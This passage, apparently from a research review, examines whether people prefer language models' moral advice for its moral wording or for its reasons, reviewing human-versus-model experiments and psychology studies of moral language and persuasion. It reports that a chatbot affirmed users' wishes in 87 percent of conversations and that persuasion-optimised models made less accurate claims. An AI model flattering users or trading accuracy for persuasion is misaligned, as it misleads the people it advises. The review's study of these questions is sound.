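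Some of the participants' answers may seem to support the stylistic explanation. In the second part of the experiment, the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Eighty percent of participants were right more than half the time. When asked how the passages seemed to differ, 70 percent selected word choice.

That figure is weak evidence of why people had preferred GPT-4's passages earlier. The question was about differences between the passages, and someone can notice a difference without being influenced by it. Participants also answered it after learning that a machine was involved, so they may have listed what they expect of machines. Exactly as many people selected length as selected word choice, and 37 percent selected grammar, even though the researchers had corrected the grammar in both sets of passages.

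People correctly identified GPT-4 about 73 percent of the time for the conventional transgressions and 70 percent for the moral ones, but their preference for it was stronger for the moral ones. This is some reason to doubt a simple stylistic account, in which the same features gave GPT-4 away and made people prefer it. If that account were right, people should have recognized GPT-4 most easily where they preferred it most. However, the difference in accuracy is small, and with five acts of each kind it could easily come from the choice of acts.

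### Ten pairs are a small sample of texts

On each question, 286 people judged ten pairs, for a total of 2,860 choices. That is plenty to estimate how Americans rate these ten pairs, but far too few to determine which feature of the texts produced the ratings. For that purpose the sample size is closer to ten, because recruiting more people to read the same passages adds no variety in wording.

Suppose a researcher calculates, for every pair, how much higher the moral density of GPT-4's passage is than that of the student's, and then checks whether GPT-4 won by more in the pairs where this difference was larger. If the researcher treats the 2,860 choices as independent, a correlation of just 0.04 counts as statistically significant. If the ten pairs are the units, the correlation has to reach 0.63. A correlation of 0.5 would be impressive in most of psychology, but with ten pairs its 95 percent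 confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.86, so the true relationship could be very strong or slightly negative. A proper analysis would treat the passages as a sample from the many that students and GPT-4 could have written, just as it treats the participants as a sample of people. (Statisticians do this with what they call a mixed-effects model.)

Testing many features raises the risk of a false positive. Programs such as LIWC report dozens of categories, and a researcher who tests 20 unrelated ones at the usual 5 percent threshold has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" result even if none has any effect. With only ten pairs, that false result would also look large, because only large correlations pass the threshold.

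The features also occur together. GPT-4's passages are longer, which leaves room for more reasons, and the extra reasons may add moral words. Language models also tend to use more complex grammar and less informal language than people do. The robbery passages differ in length, moral density and reasons, so a participant who preferred GPT-4's could have been responding to any of these.

Statistical adjustment can separate such features only to the extent that they vary independently. If the gaps in moral density and length were correlated at 0.8 across the ten pairs, an estimate of the effect of moral density that adjusts for length would be about as imprecise as one from fewer than four pairs in which the two gaps were uncorrelated. Complexity and the number of reasons would also need adjusting for, which would leave almost nothing to estimate from.

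### What a recount can show, and what needs new texts

The moral words in the passages are still worth counting. The 2024 data are public and the passages are in the paper's supplement, so anyone can measure the density of moral words in all twenty and compare it with the ratings for each pair. A negative result would be the most useful. If GPT-4's passages were no denser in moral words than the students', or if people preferred them just as strongly in pairs where the student's passage was denser, moral words would be a poor explanation of the preference. The researcher would have to choose the word list before looking at the ratings.

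A positive result would be less informative. If GPT-4 won by more in the pairs where its passage was denser in moral words, that would justify an experiment on those words, but the same pattern would appear if the denser passages had better reasons. Existing ratings therefore can't provide an estimate of Δ, even with careful word counts.

Collecting more pairs of the same kind would solve only part of the problem. A researcher would need about 85 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, which is feasible. But if GPT-4 usually writes at greater length, more formally and in more moral terms, those features will be correlated in 85 pairs as they were in ten. Separating their effects requires texts written so that length, formality and moral vocabulary vary independently.

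Aharoni and colleagues propose two ways to improve their materials. One is to match features such as length more closely, which would remove one rival explanation and leave the others. The other is to avoid style altogether by comparing non-linguistic responses, such as illustrations. That would remove the moral words, but it would probably remove most of the argument too, because ideas such as a violation of personal autonomy seem hard to draw.

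An experiment that changes only the wording is a better model. *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) tested how softened terms for bribery and fraud affect judgments of the people who commit them. Across several studies with 3,081 participants in total, the terms influenced moral judgments and how people wanted to respond to the wrongdoing. So wording can alter moral judgments even when the events are meant to stay the same. But the participants were judging an act rather than an argument about it, and a softer term may also suggest a milder act, as "took" does in place of "stole".

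A researcher could rewrite each robbery passage in a plain version and a moralized version, keeping the reasons the same and all the versions equal in length, and have people compare them. Suppose people prefer GPT-4's passage to the student's 60 percent of the time in the original versions. If they still prefer GPT-4's 58 percent of the time when both are plain, the reasons account for most of the preference. If the figure falls to 51 percent, the reply is right to credit style for this pair. Comparing the plain and moralized versions of the same reasons would then show how much of the difference comes from moral words rather than from length or other features of style.

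## Other comparisons of human and machine moral advice

If style explains GPT-4's lead over the students, a model's lead should shrink when researchers make its writing more like a person's. In some other experiments comparing moral advice from people and language models, researchers left the model's style alone. In one, they gave the model a sample of writing by the person it was compared with, and in another they rewrote its answers to look human. The model's lead was generally smaller where researchers had intervened in its style, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that style is only one possible reason.

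### Models writing in their own style

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports two comparisons. In the first, 501 US adults rated moral explanations from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those from other people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes the differences as small.

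The second comparison used a much stronger human adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column. Nine hundred people rated advice from Appiah and from a newer model, GPT-4o, on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but not significantly more nuanced.

The result for nuance fits the moral-words explanation fairly well. Words such as "wrong" and "betrayal" make advice sound principled but also certain, so they should help a writer seem moral more than they help the writer seem nuanced. But Appiah is a professional philosopher whose advice may be especially nuanced, which could produce the same result whatever words GPT-4o used.

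Dillion and colleagues also compared the wording of the advice and found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah. According to The Decoder, this could partly explain GPT-4o's higher ratings but was not the only factor.

Fifty dilemmas are a much better basis for such an analysis than the ten in the 2024 experiment by Aharoni and colleagues. Across 50 pairs, a correlation between moral density and ratings has to reach only about 0.28 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.63 across ten. But GPT-4o's extra moral words may have come with extra reasons. All the human advice also came from one writer, Appiah. If he uses fewer moral words than most people who give advice, the difference in wording may be due more to his style than to GPT-4o's.

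A more recent experiment found a far larger lead. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant, and the researchers told them truthfully which it was. People rated the chatbot's advice as better, with an effect size of d = 0.89. (This is the difference between the two averages, divided by the typical spread of the ratings. At 0.89, a random rating of the chatbot's advice would beat a random rating of a person's about 74 percent of the time, if the ratings follow a bell curve.)

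Moral wording is unlikely to explain much of that lead. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisers, and much more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations. It also affirmed what the other person wanted to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. The preference for the chatbot's advice did not carry over into planned donations, which averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant.

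Even when length is similar, a model's natural style differs from a person's in more than moral vocabulary. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) used word lists to compare online advice from people and language models. People used about five times as much action language (such as "you can leave") as validating language (such as "that sounds really hard"). The models used about four times as much validating language as action language. Raters who prefer a model's advice might therefore like its sympathy, which need not involve moral words.

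Models may also earn higher ratings partly because they raise more considerations. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had models list what a good analysis of a moral dilemma should cover, and compared their lists with lists by professional philosophers. Three leading models covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points. In a further comparison of 11 models on 100 dilemmas, points found only in the models' lists outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' lists by 2.26 to 1. However, when the three leading models wrote ordinary answers to the dilemmas instead of lists, they covered only 68 to 72 percent of the philosophers' points.

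### GPT-4 with a sample of the columnist's writing

At the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, compared GPT-4 with Appiah while trying to keep their styles similar. They used 20 letters that the *Times* had published between May and August 2023. Their version of GPT-4 dated from March, so it could not have seen Appiah's replies. (Dillion and colleagues' GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns in their sample, because its training data partly overlapped with them in time.)

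The researchers told GPT-4 that it was an ethicist who answers readers' questions in the first person, usually in three or four paragraphs. They also gave it Appiah's reply to a different letter as a model of style. They revised these instructions repeatedly until the answers had about the right format. Appiah's replies averaged 343 words and GPT-4's 323.

Online participants, Wharton MBA students, and a panel of academics and clergy judged the advice without knowing its source. In each group, some people rated single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7, while others saw both replies to a letter and chose the more useful one.

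| Raters | Average rating, Appiah | Average rating, GPT-4 | Chose Appiah | Chose GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 206 | 311 |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 128 | 135 |
| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 49 | 61 |

The ratings are nearly tied in all three groups, and so are the MBA students' choices. The experts chose GPT-4 55 percent of the time, but only about a dozen people made those 110 choices. Within the margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

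Online participants who rated single replies scored the two sources almost identically, but those who compared replies side by side chose GPT-4's 60 percent of the time. Direct comparison is probably more sensitive, since it removes the differences between strict and lenient raters and between easy and hard letters. It may also draw attention to small differences in wording.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) then used the same 20 letters in their main experiment, reported in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They split 642 online participants into three groups. One group saw no advice and said whether they would rather get it from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4 percent of the letters. A second group read both replies with their sources named and found GPT-4's more useful 46.8 percent of the time. The third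 group read both without knowing the sources and chose GPT-4's 53.7 percent of the time.

Only the third group allows a comparison of the advice itself, and GPT-4's lead in that group was very small. The group's usefulness ratings also favored GPT-4, but by only 0.11 points out of 7, which was not statistically significant. Naming the sources reduced GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points, nearly twice its lead over an even split when the sources were hidden.

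Participants did not always like GPT-4's advice more once they had read it. For four letters, the group that read the advice with its sources named chose the AI less often than the group that saw no advice. Meincke and colleagues thought these letters were less emotional than the others. One was about people who claim beach spots and then leave their things unattended. Appiah also told these letter writers clearly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract. This is an after-the-fact reading of four cases, but it suggests that participants cared about what the advice recommended.

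It is less clear whether the researchers matched the features of style that matter here. They adjusted the instructions only to improve the format and did no qualitative analysis of the answers. In one letter, a man asks whether to tell his spouse about a secret trust fund. GPT-4's reply opens with an 84-word paragraph that includes "honesty" twice, "trust" twice (not counting "trust fund"), and "ethical", "deception", "breaches" and "mistrust" once each. If all of these count as moral words, the paragraph has 9.5 per 100 words.

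The sample of Appiah's writing also contains moral words. Its second paragraph has 104 words, including "coercion" three times and "decent", "decency" and "wrong" once each, or 5.8 moral words per 100. The counts show that advice matched for length and format can still differ considerably in moral density, but the paragraphs answer different letters, so GPT-4 may not generally have used more moral words than Appiah. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance of the advice and its delivery together.

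### Shorter answers with spelling mistakes

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri went further in *A moral Turing test* and had a model rewrite the machine's answers. Their 60 scenarios covered ordinary choices and moral dilemmas. In the "personal" dilemmas, someone has to cause harm directly, for example by pushing a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Thirty people and two versions of GPT-3.5, davinci-002 and the newer davinci-003, gave a yes-or-no verdict on each scenario and explained their verdicts. Other participants then guessed whether each answer came from a person or an AI, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the explanation.

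In the personal dilemmas, participants agreed with the models more than with people. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's answers to keep the meaning, avoid abstract concepts, stay under 120 characters, include occasional spelling mistakes and imitate three human examples. When a new group read these versions, the machine no longer had an advantage in the personal dilemmas.

The comparison mixes two models, so it is weaker evidence that style mattered than it appears. In the original answers, only davinci-003 had a statistically reliable advantage (d = 0.67). Davinci-002's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance (d = 0.31), and its answers were the only ones rewritten. The test that found a significant change compared all three sets of answers at once (davinci-002, davinci-003 and the rewritten answers), and the set accounted for about 6 percent of the variation.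 Some of that change may therefore come from the difference between the two models.

Besides changing the answers' length and moral wording, the rewriting probably removed reasons. One of davinci-002's original answers, about whether to kill a son to save the rest of the family, is about 320 characters long. It begins with the claim that killing someone is never appropriate and gives the reason, that human life is inherently valuable, only in the second sentence. A version under 120 characters would have to compress this severely, and the instruction to avoid abstract concepts would tend to remove phrases such as "inherently valuable".

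Participants agreed less with answers that they thought an AI had written, and the rewriting made the machine's answers harder to recognize. If the rewriting helped remove the machine's advantage, it did so even though this should have increased agreement with the machine's answers.

Length and typos did not predict agreement when the researchers tested them separately, although the paper's abstract lists them among the cues that influenced agreement. They did predict whether participants thought an answer came from a person. The researchers also trained a program to predict agreement from an answer's words and checked which words its predictions relied on. "Save", "lives" and "deaths" were associated with disagreement, and "murder" with agreement.

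These words probably show which side an answer takes more than how moralized it is. Someone who defends pushing the person off the bridge will write about saving lives, and someone who opposes it may call it murder. Many participants rejected such harmful trade-offs, and half of the agreement score was about the verdict. A participant who thinks the push is wrong would therefore tend to disagree with an answer containing "save", however well the writer argued. The link between "murder" and agreement has the same problem, so it doesn't clearly support the moral-words explanation, even though "murder" is a strongly moral word. A broad list of harm words would also count both "deaths" and "murder", so a single density score would combine words that had opposite relationships with agreement.

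### A warm or a competent chatbot

None of these experiments varied the tone of the advice while keeping its content fixed. An experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao comes closer, although it did not compare machines with people. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* that 447 participants in China each had a 20-turn chat about personal stress with a chatbot that was either warm, supportive and used emojis, or formal, logical and efficient. Participants then read a moral dilemma, which involved deaths in one version and less serious harm in the other. The chatbot gave a pre-written answer, which either accepted a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refused to cause harm.

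Tone alone had little effect on whether participants thought the chatbot could make moral choices or feel moral emotions. But when the harm was less serious, participants tended to see the warm chatbot as more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotions. When lives were at stake, they attributed more moral emotion to the competent chatbot, especially if it recommended accepting one harm to prevent a worse one.

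The warm chatbot did not do better in both cases, which suggests that readers judge whether a tone suits the situation rather than simply preferring emotional language. Emotional words could therefore raise ratings of an answer about a small wrong and lower ratings of one about a catastrophe, and an experiment that averaged over both could find no effect. The 2024 Moral Turing Test found no effect of emotion, but that result calls for caution because its scenarios ranged from table manners to armed robbery.

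But the evidence for this pattern is limited. The study combined two tones, two levels of harm and two kinds of recommendation, which leaves about 56 people for each of the eight combinations if each participant saw only one. Participants also rated the chatbot rather than the quality of its argument, and they formed their impression of its tone mostly during a conversation about stress. A warm personality is also much broader than a few extra moral or emotional words in an answer.

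### Why the pattern is only suggestive

The four comparisons between models and people differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Study | Model | Its style | Human writers | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dillion and colleagues, second comparison | GPT-4o | Its own | Appiah | How moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, correct and nuanced |
| Maier and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5 | Its own | Other participants, in live chat | Quality of the advice and the adviser |
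| Meincke and colleagues | GPT-4 | Based on a sample of Appiah's | Appiah | Usefulness |
| *A moral Turing test* | GPT-3.5 | Its own, then shortened with typos | 30 participants | Agreement with verdict and explanation |

The fairest comparison is between the two studies that used Appiah's column, because the human writer is the same. GPT-4o led when it wrote freely, and GPT-4 was close to a tie when it had a sample of Appiah's writing. But GPT-4o is a newer model whose training data may have included some of the columns, and the studies used different letters and asked different questions. The results may not differ much, since a "slight" lead in ratings could easily correspond to being chosen 54 or 57 percent of the time. Meincke and colleagues also note that earlier research found results similar to their pilot without giving the model a sample of the columnist's writing.

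Results also vary when style stays the same. Online participants who didn't know the source chose GPT-4's advice 60 percent of the time in the Wharton pilot and 53.7 percent in the later experiment. Both studies used the same 20 letters and the same approach to style, so chance or small differences in procedure can apparently shift the result by about six points. Most effects of moral wording would probably be no larger.

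Knowing or suspecting the source of moral advice can also affect how people judge it. The University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* describes research in which people were averse to moral advice from an AI even when a human adviser gave identical advice. Maier and colleagues' participants knew which advice came from the chatbot, yet rated it far above people's advice. The chatbot's advice was much longer and more detailed, which probably outweighed any aversion.

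In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) suggest that people may find language models morally credible because their answers are polished and rich in moral language and empathy. They cite Dillion and colleagues, Aharoni and colleagues, the 2025 critique that offers style as the explanation, and Aharoni and Nahmias's reply to it. But their survey asked 758 people to imagine getting advice from a chatbot, so it could not test this explanation. None of the experiments comparing people with models tested it directly either, because none changed the density of moral language while keeping the reasons the same.

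The Wharton materials are public, so anyone could count the moral words in the 20 pairs of replies. If GPT-4's replies contain moral words at a much higher rate than Appiah's, the near tie is some evidence against the moral-words explanation, because the extra words gave GPT-4 very little advantage. If the rates are about equal, the explanation predicts the near tie.

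## Experiments on how moral wording changes trust and persuasion

Moral words might lead raters to judge an argument more favorably for at least three reasons. Raters may take the words as a sign that the writer is a good person, and trust the argument because they trust the writer. The words may catch their attention. Or raters may mistake a moral label for an explanation, so that an argument with more labels seems to have more reasons. Psychologists have studied all three mechanisms, but they have mostly measured outcomes such as trust in a person or how often people share a post, rather than the judged quality of an ethical argument.

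### Moral words as a sign of character

When the tenant's second adviser calls the landlord cruel, he also implies that he would have returned the deposit himself. Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, tested whether people draw this kind of inference. They found that condemning a misdeed makes someone seem morally good, and does so more convincingly than claiming to behave well. This is a little odd, since "I never download music illegally" directly describes the speaker's behavior, while "illegal downloading is wrong" only states an opinion. Perhaps people discount the claim about behavior as boasting.

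*We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that participants thought worse of a character who illegally downloaded music after condemning the practice than of one who did so after denying that they did it. The researchers also tested an "honest hypocrite", who condemns a misdeed but admits to committing it. If people dislike hypocrites for failing to live up to their own standards, participants should have disliked this character too, but they didn't. They were less lenient when the character admitted to an unrelated misdeed instead. People therefore seem to resent hypocrites for giving a false impression, which suggests that condemning a misdeed leads others to think the speaker doesn't commit it.

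The impression may sometimes be accurate. *Hidden Paths from Morality to Cooperation* argues that people who make moral judgments later act more morally, and that others expect this and trust them more.

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, looked at the kind of moral judgment a person makes. A deontological, or duty-based, judgment treats certain acts, such as killing, as wrong whatever the consequences. A consequentialist judgment favors the act with the best outcome, even if that means killing one person to save five. According to *The costs of being consequentialist*, a follow-up, participants rated people who refused the sacrifice as more moral and trustworthy, and gave them more money in a trust game. (In this game, one player decides how much money to hand over, the experimenters increase the amount, and the other player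 decides how much to give back. Handing over a lot is a bet that the other player is honest.)

The main finding has been successfully replicated at least once, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, according to FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. But Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) noted in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* that earlier studies had used a narrow set of dilemmas. When they tried others, deontologists were not always trusted more than utilitarians. The trust may also be misplaced. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, which used the same kind of game, people who made duty-based judgments seemed more trustworthy than consequentialists but were no more trustworthy.

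Applying these experiments to the quality of an argument takes two further steps, and both are shaky. One is to apply findings about verdicts to words. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five has reached a different conclusion from someone who agrees to it, so the comparison does not hold the verdict fixed, as Δ requires. Pizarro's own explanation, in a Cornell release carried by Newswise, also concerns the content of the view. He says people like those who stick to such rules because the rules stress respect for other people's wishes. Words such as "duty" and "right" might earn some of the same trust because people with such views use them, but the experiments did not test this.

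The character explanation also assumes that readers who trust a writer more will give the argument more credit. In one study from *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), an AI adviser gave some participants sensible answers and others tangential ones before advising everyone on an everyday moral dilemma. Participants who had received tangential answers trusted the adviser much less, but the researchers found no sign that its advice influenced them less. Trust may affect ratings of quality more than it affects whether people change their minds, since a rater who likes the writer can easily add a point. The character explanation depends on this, but it is a guess.

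### Moral words as a draw on attention

In 2017 the psychologist William Brady and colleagues counted moral-emotional words in Twitter posts. These words, such as "kill" and "compassion", appear on both a moral and an emotional word list. Posts got about 20 percent more retweets for each additional moral-emotional word. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reanalyzed the 313,002 posts and got the same results. After adjusting for features such as the poster's number of followers, they found that retweets increased by 17 percent per word for posts on same-sex marriage, 19 percent for gun control and 24 percent for climate change.

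*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* summarizes the usual explanation of moral contagion: moral-emotional words attract attention because they stand out, people share them to reinforce their group's identity, and the platform's design amplifies both tendencies.

Burton and colleagues then applied the method to six other collections of tweets. Before they adjusted for other variables, moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in only two of them, on COVID-19 and on the Mueller report into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. They could make the original adjustments only for those two. With the adjustments, the COVID-19 effect fell from 15 percent to a statistically insignificant 1 percent, while the Mueller effect fell only from 28 percent to 27 percent.

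They also tested a deliberately absurd predictor, the count of the letters X, Y and Z. It predicted more sharing in four of the six collections and, as a single predictor, beat the moral-emotional word count in five. With tens of thousands of posts, almost any feature of a text will be related to something that matters, so a statistically significant link between a kind of word and an outcome is weak evidence that the words caused it. The same is true of a correlation between moral density and ratings in a large set of existing answers.

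Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. Their preregistered replication on 849,266 posts found an increase of 15 percent per word, and their meta-analysis of 27 studies from five laboratories found 12 percent. (FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* gives 13 percent, with a confidence interval from 6 to 20.) These results answer the charge that the original result was a fluke of three topics. They do less to address the XYZ problem, because pooling correlations only makes the estimate of the correlation more precise.

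Brady and Van Bavel (2025) ran five experiments with 2,498 participants and found that adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made people more willing to share them. So the effect on sharing is probably real, though smaller than the first estimate and dependent on the topic.

But sharing a post doesn't necessarily mean judging it to be good, since people share posts to mock them, to warn friends or to show which side they are on. The number of shares also depends on how many people saw the post. If 20 of the 1,000 people who see one post share it, and 10 of the 200 who see another do, the first post gets twice as many shares, but a smaller fraction of the people who saw it shared it (2% rather than 5%).

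Language that gets a petition shared more does not necessarily get it more signatures. Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, analyzed about 1.3 million posts linking to 24,785 petitions on Change.org. Posts with more outrage got more likes and reposts, but the petitions did not get more signatures. Among petitions whose posts had spread equally widely, those promoted with more outrage had slightly fewer signatures. This last result needs some care because outrage helps a petition spread and spreading brings signatures, so holding spread fixed removes the main way that outrage could help. Dolan (2025), in *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*, reports that language about acting together or caring for others went with more signatures but not with more sharing.

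The power of moral words to catch attention should matter less to a rater than to someone scrolling through a feed, because a rater comparing two answers has to read both. Moral words could still stand out within an answer. A rater who remembers the word "cruel" better than a plain detail, such as the terms of a lease, might give the answer extra credit for making its point vividly. None of the sharing studies tests this possibility.

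### Moral words mistaken for reasons

The experiment closest to this question is about neuroscience. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. Some explanations were good, and others were bad because they only restated the finding. Half of each kind also included irrelevant information about the brain. Participants rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to 3. The table gives the average ratings from 81 adults with no training in neuroscience.

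| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.86 | 0.90 | +0.04 |
| Bad | −0.73 | 0.16 | +0.89 |

The irrelevant sentence barely changed ratings of good explanations, but it moved bad ones from unsatisfying to slightly satisfying. Students taking a neuroscience course made much the same mistake. Experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when they included the irrelevant material.

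The extra sentence also made the explanations longer, which could account for the higher ratings. In 2015 Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins reported that longer explanations got higher ratings, but that neuroscience also raised ratings independently of length.

Researchers could test moral wording with nearly the same design, because it varies the quality of the reasoning and the presence of a cue separately. They could take a circular argument, such as "Tom's act was wrong because people shouldn't do things like that", and add "It was a violation of basic decency." The added sentence seems to identify what was wrong with the act, but it leaves out what decency requires and how Tom fell short of it.

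This is only an analogy, and moral words may work less well. People who know little about the brain have to take a claim about frontal lobes on trust, but most people think they can judge a claim about decency for themselves. They are also used to hearing moral language from people who want something from them. Researchers would also find it harder to show that a moral word is irrelevant. Neuroscientists can agree that a reference to a brain region explains nothing, but a thick word such as "dishonest" can itself be a reason.

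If the analogy holds, moral words should help bad arguments much more than good ones. An experiment that used only well-reasoned arguments could find almost no effect and miss the cases where the bias matters most.

### Making arguments more or less emotional

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, came closer to using matched rewrites. They collected 250 pairs of English and German arguments. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on the same topic, but one was emotional and the other calm. GPT-4o then wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the calm one. People chose which argument they found more convincing in the original pairs and in the pairs that contained rewrites.

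The rewriting seems to have preserved the content fairly well. Other people compared 50 of the rewrites with their originals and rated their similarity 4.5 out of 5 on average, where 4 meant that minor details differed and 5 meant that only the style or tone did.

In each of the five sets of arguments, between 54 and 62 percent of judgments did not change with the wording. In the three sets from parliamentary debates, judgments moved in favor of the more emotional wording more often than against it, by an average of 8 percentage points. In a set from an online portal, shifts in the two directions were about equally common. In a set of German arguments about health, law, finance and politics, emotional wording hurt in 30 percent of cases and helped in 14 percent. Chen and Eger suggest that arguments on those topics need factual evidence.

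Some of these differences may come from how the changes were counted. If a rater preferred the emotional argument in the original pair, any change of mind counts for emotion, because the rater can only switch away from that argument after it was made calmer or the other was made more emotional. If the rater first preferred the calm argument, any change counts against emotion. Suppose raters prefer the emotional argument in 60 of 100 original pairs and the calm one in 40, and then change their minds at random 40 percent of the time. That gives 24 changes for emotion, 16 against and 60 unchanged judgments. Emotion appears to have an 8-point lead, although the wording had no effect.

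That is uncomfortably close to the result for the parliamentary debates. The original preferences need to be taken into account before the lead can be attributed to emotion, though the closeness doesn't mean that the result is noise. The same applies to the German set, where readers may have preferred the calm arguments from the start.

The experiment also varied emotion in general rather than moral condemnation. The kind of emotion probably matters, since earlier work that Chen and Eger cite found that joy and pride make arguments more convincing and anger makes them less so. Words like "cruel" and "heartless" surely express something closer to anger than to joy.

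### Moral appeals against facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults in which language models tried to change people's opinions on political issues. In each conversation, the researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions. These included simply being as persuasive as possible, using moral reframing (arguing for a position in terms of the listener's own moral values), and giving facts and evidence.

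The instruction to use facts was the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.60 percentage points on average, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing was significantly less persuasive than the basic instruction.

This result counts against the idea that moral language is generally persuasive, but it doesn't show that moral words make an argument less persuasive when everything else stays the same. The instructions changed the content of the models' arguments as well as their wording. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to give facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Moral reframing may have done poorly because it left less room for facts, or because the models guessed people's values badly. In a matched rewrite, by contrast, the moralized version keeps all the facts.

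The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Listeners may have been responding to the appearance of evidence. If so, factual-sounding detail is a surface cue like moral vocabulary, and perhaps a stronger one.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans. Messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 shifted support for policies by about 2 to 4 points out of 100, roughly as much as messages written by ordinary people. Readers thought that whoever wrote the models' messages was better informed, more logical and less angry than the human authors, but no more or less moral. The models' messages also persuaded more when readers thought the author had used facts, logic and a dispassionate voice. This is a correlation, and people may describe a message as logical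 because they already agree with it. Even so, it is the opposite of what one would expect if messages persuaded mainly through moral and emotional words.

Another experiment by Landes and colleagues shows how much persuasion and judged quality differ. They asked 663 people about choices such as whether to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, as agreed, or to someone online for $300. An AI adviser recommended the selfish option and gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated. The version without reasons restated the dilemma to match the others in length.

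Advice with good reasons persuaded participants no more than advice with no reasons, and absurd reasons moved them away from the recommendation. But participants clearly distinguished the three versions when asked whether the adviser had supported its recommendation with good reasons, and they rated the adviser's quality highest when it had. People can therefore recognize better reasoning without being more persuaded by it, and wording that fails to persuade might still raise a quality score. Hackenburg and colleagues' result for moral reframing is evidence only about persuasion.

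### Readers who disagree or feel lectured

Moral language can also put readers off. In the experiments on sharing, Brady and Van Bavel found that people saw partisans who shared moral-emotional messages as more committed to their own side, but less open-minded and less worthwhile for the other side to talk to. Open-mindedness is arguably part of good ethical reasoning, so a rater who thinks the writer never considered the opposing view will probably mark the reasoning down.

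The number of people condemning someone can also matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Moral Outrage Goes Viral, It Can Come Across as Bullying* describes research on outrage that many people direct at one offender. An answer that calls the landlord heartless in every paragraph might give a similar impression, even though it comes from a single adviser.

Still, a strong backlash seems uncommon, at least in what people do. The University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact, especially when combined with social norms* (2026) summarizes a meta-analysis by Xu, Mulder and colleagues on messages that invoke a moral obligation, for example to get vaccinated. Such appeals had a small positive effect on behavior. Assertive language weakened the effect, apparently because people felt it threatened their freedom to choose, but the researchers found no condition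 in which the effect became negative. In *When guilt works*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2023) report that appeals to guilt also have a small average effect, of 0.19 standard deviations.

These appeals usually concern things most people already approve of, such as recycling. Xu next plans to study polarized subjects such as climate policy, where moralizing may feel like an attack on the reader's group. An ethical question on which raters disagree is probably more like climate policy than recycling.

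### When ratings should rise, stay the same or fall

Moral wording is most likely to raise judged quality when the argument is weak, the raters have no training in judging arguments, and they already accept the verdict. The neuroscience experiment suggests the first two conditions. The third follows from the character explanation, because condemnation is unlikely to make a writer seem good to someone who thinks the target did nothing wrong. An effect should also be more likely when raters are asked a broad question, such as which answer is better, than when they are asked a narrow one.

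The best guess is that ratings will change little or not at all when an argument already gives good reasons, especially if the rater has to state those reasons. More than half of the judgments in Chen and Eger's data also didn't change.

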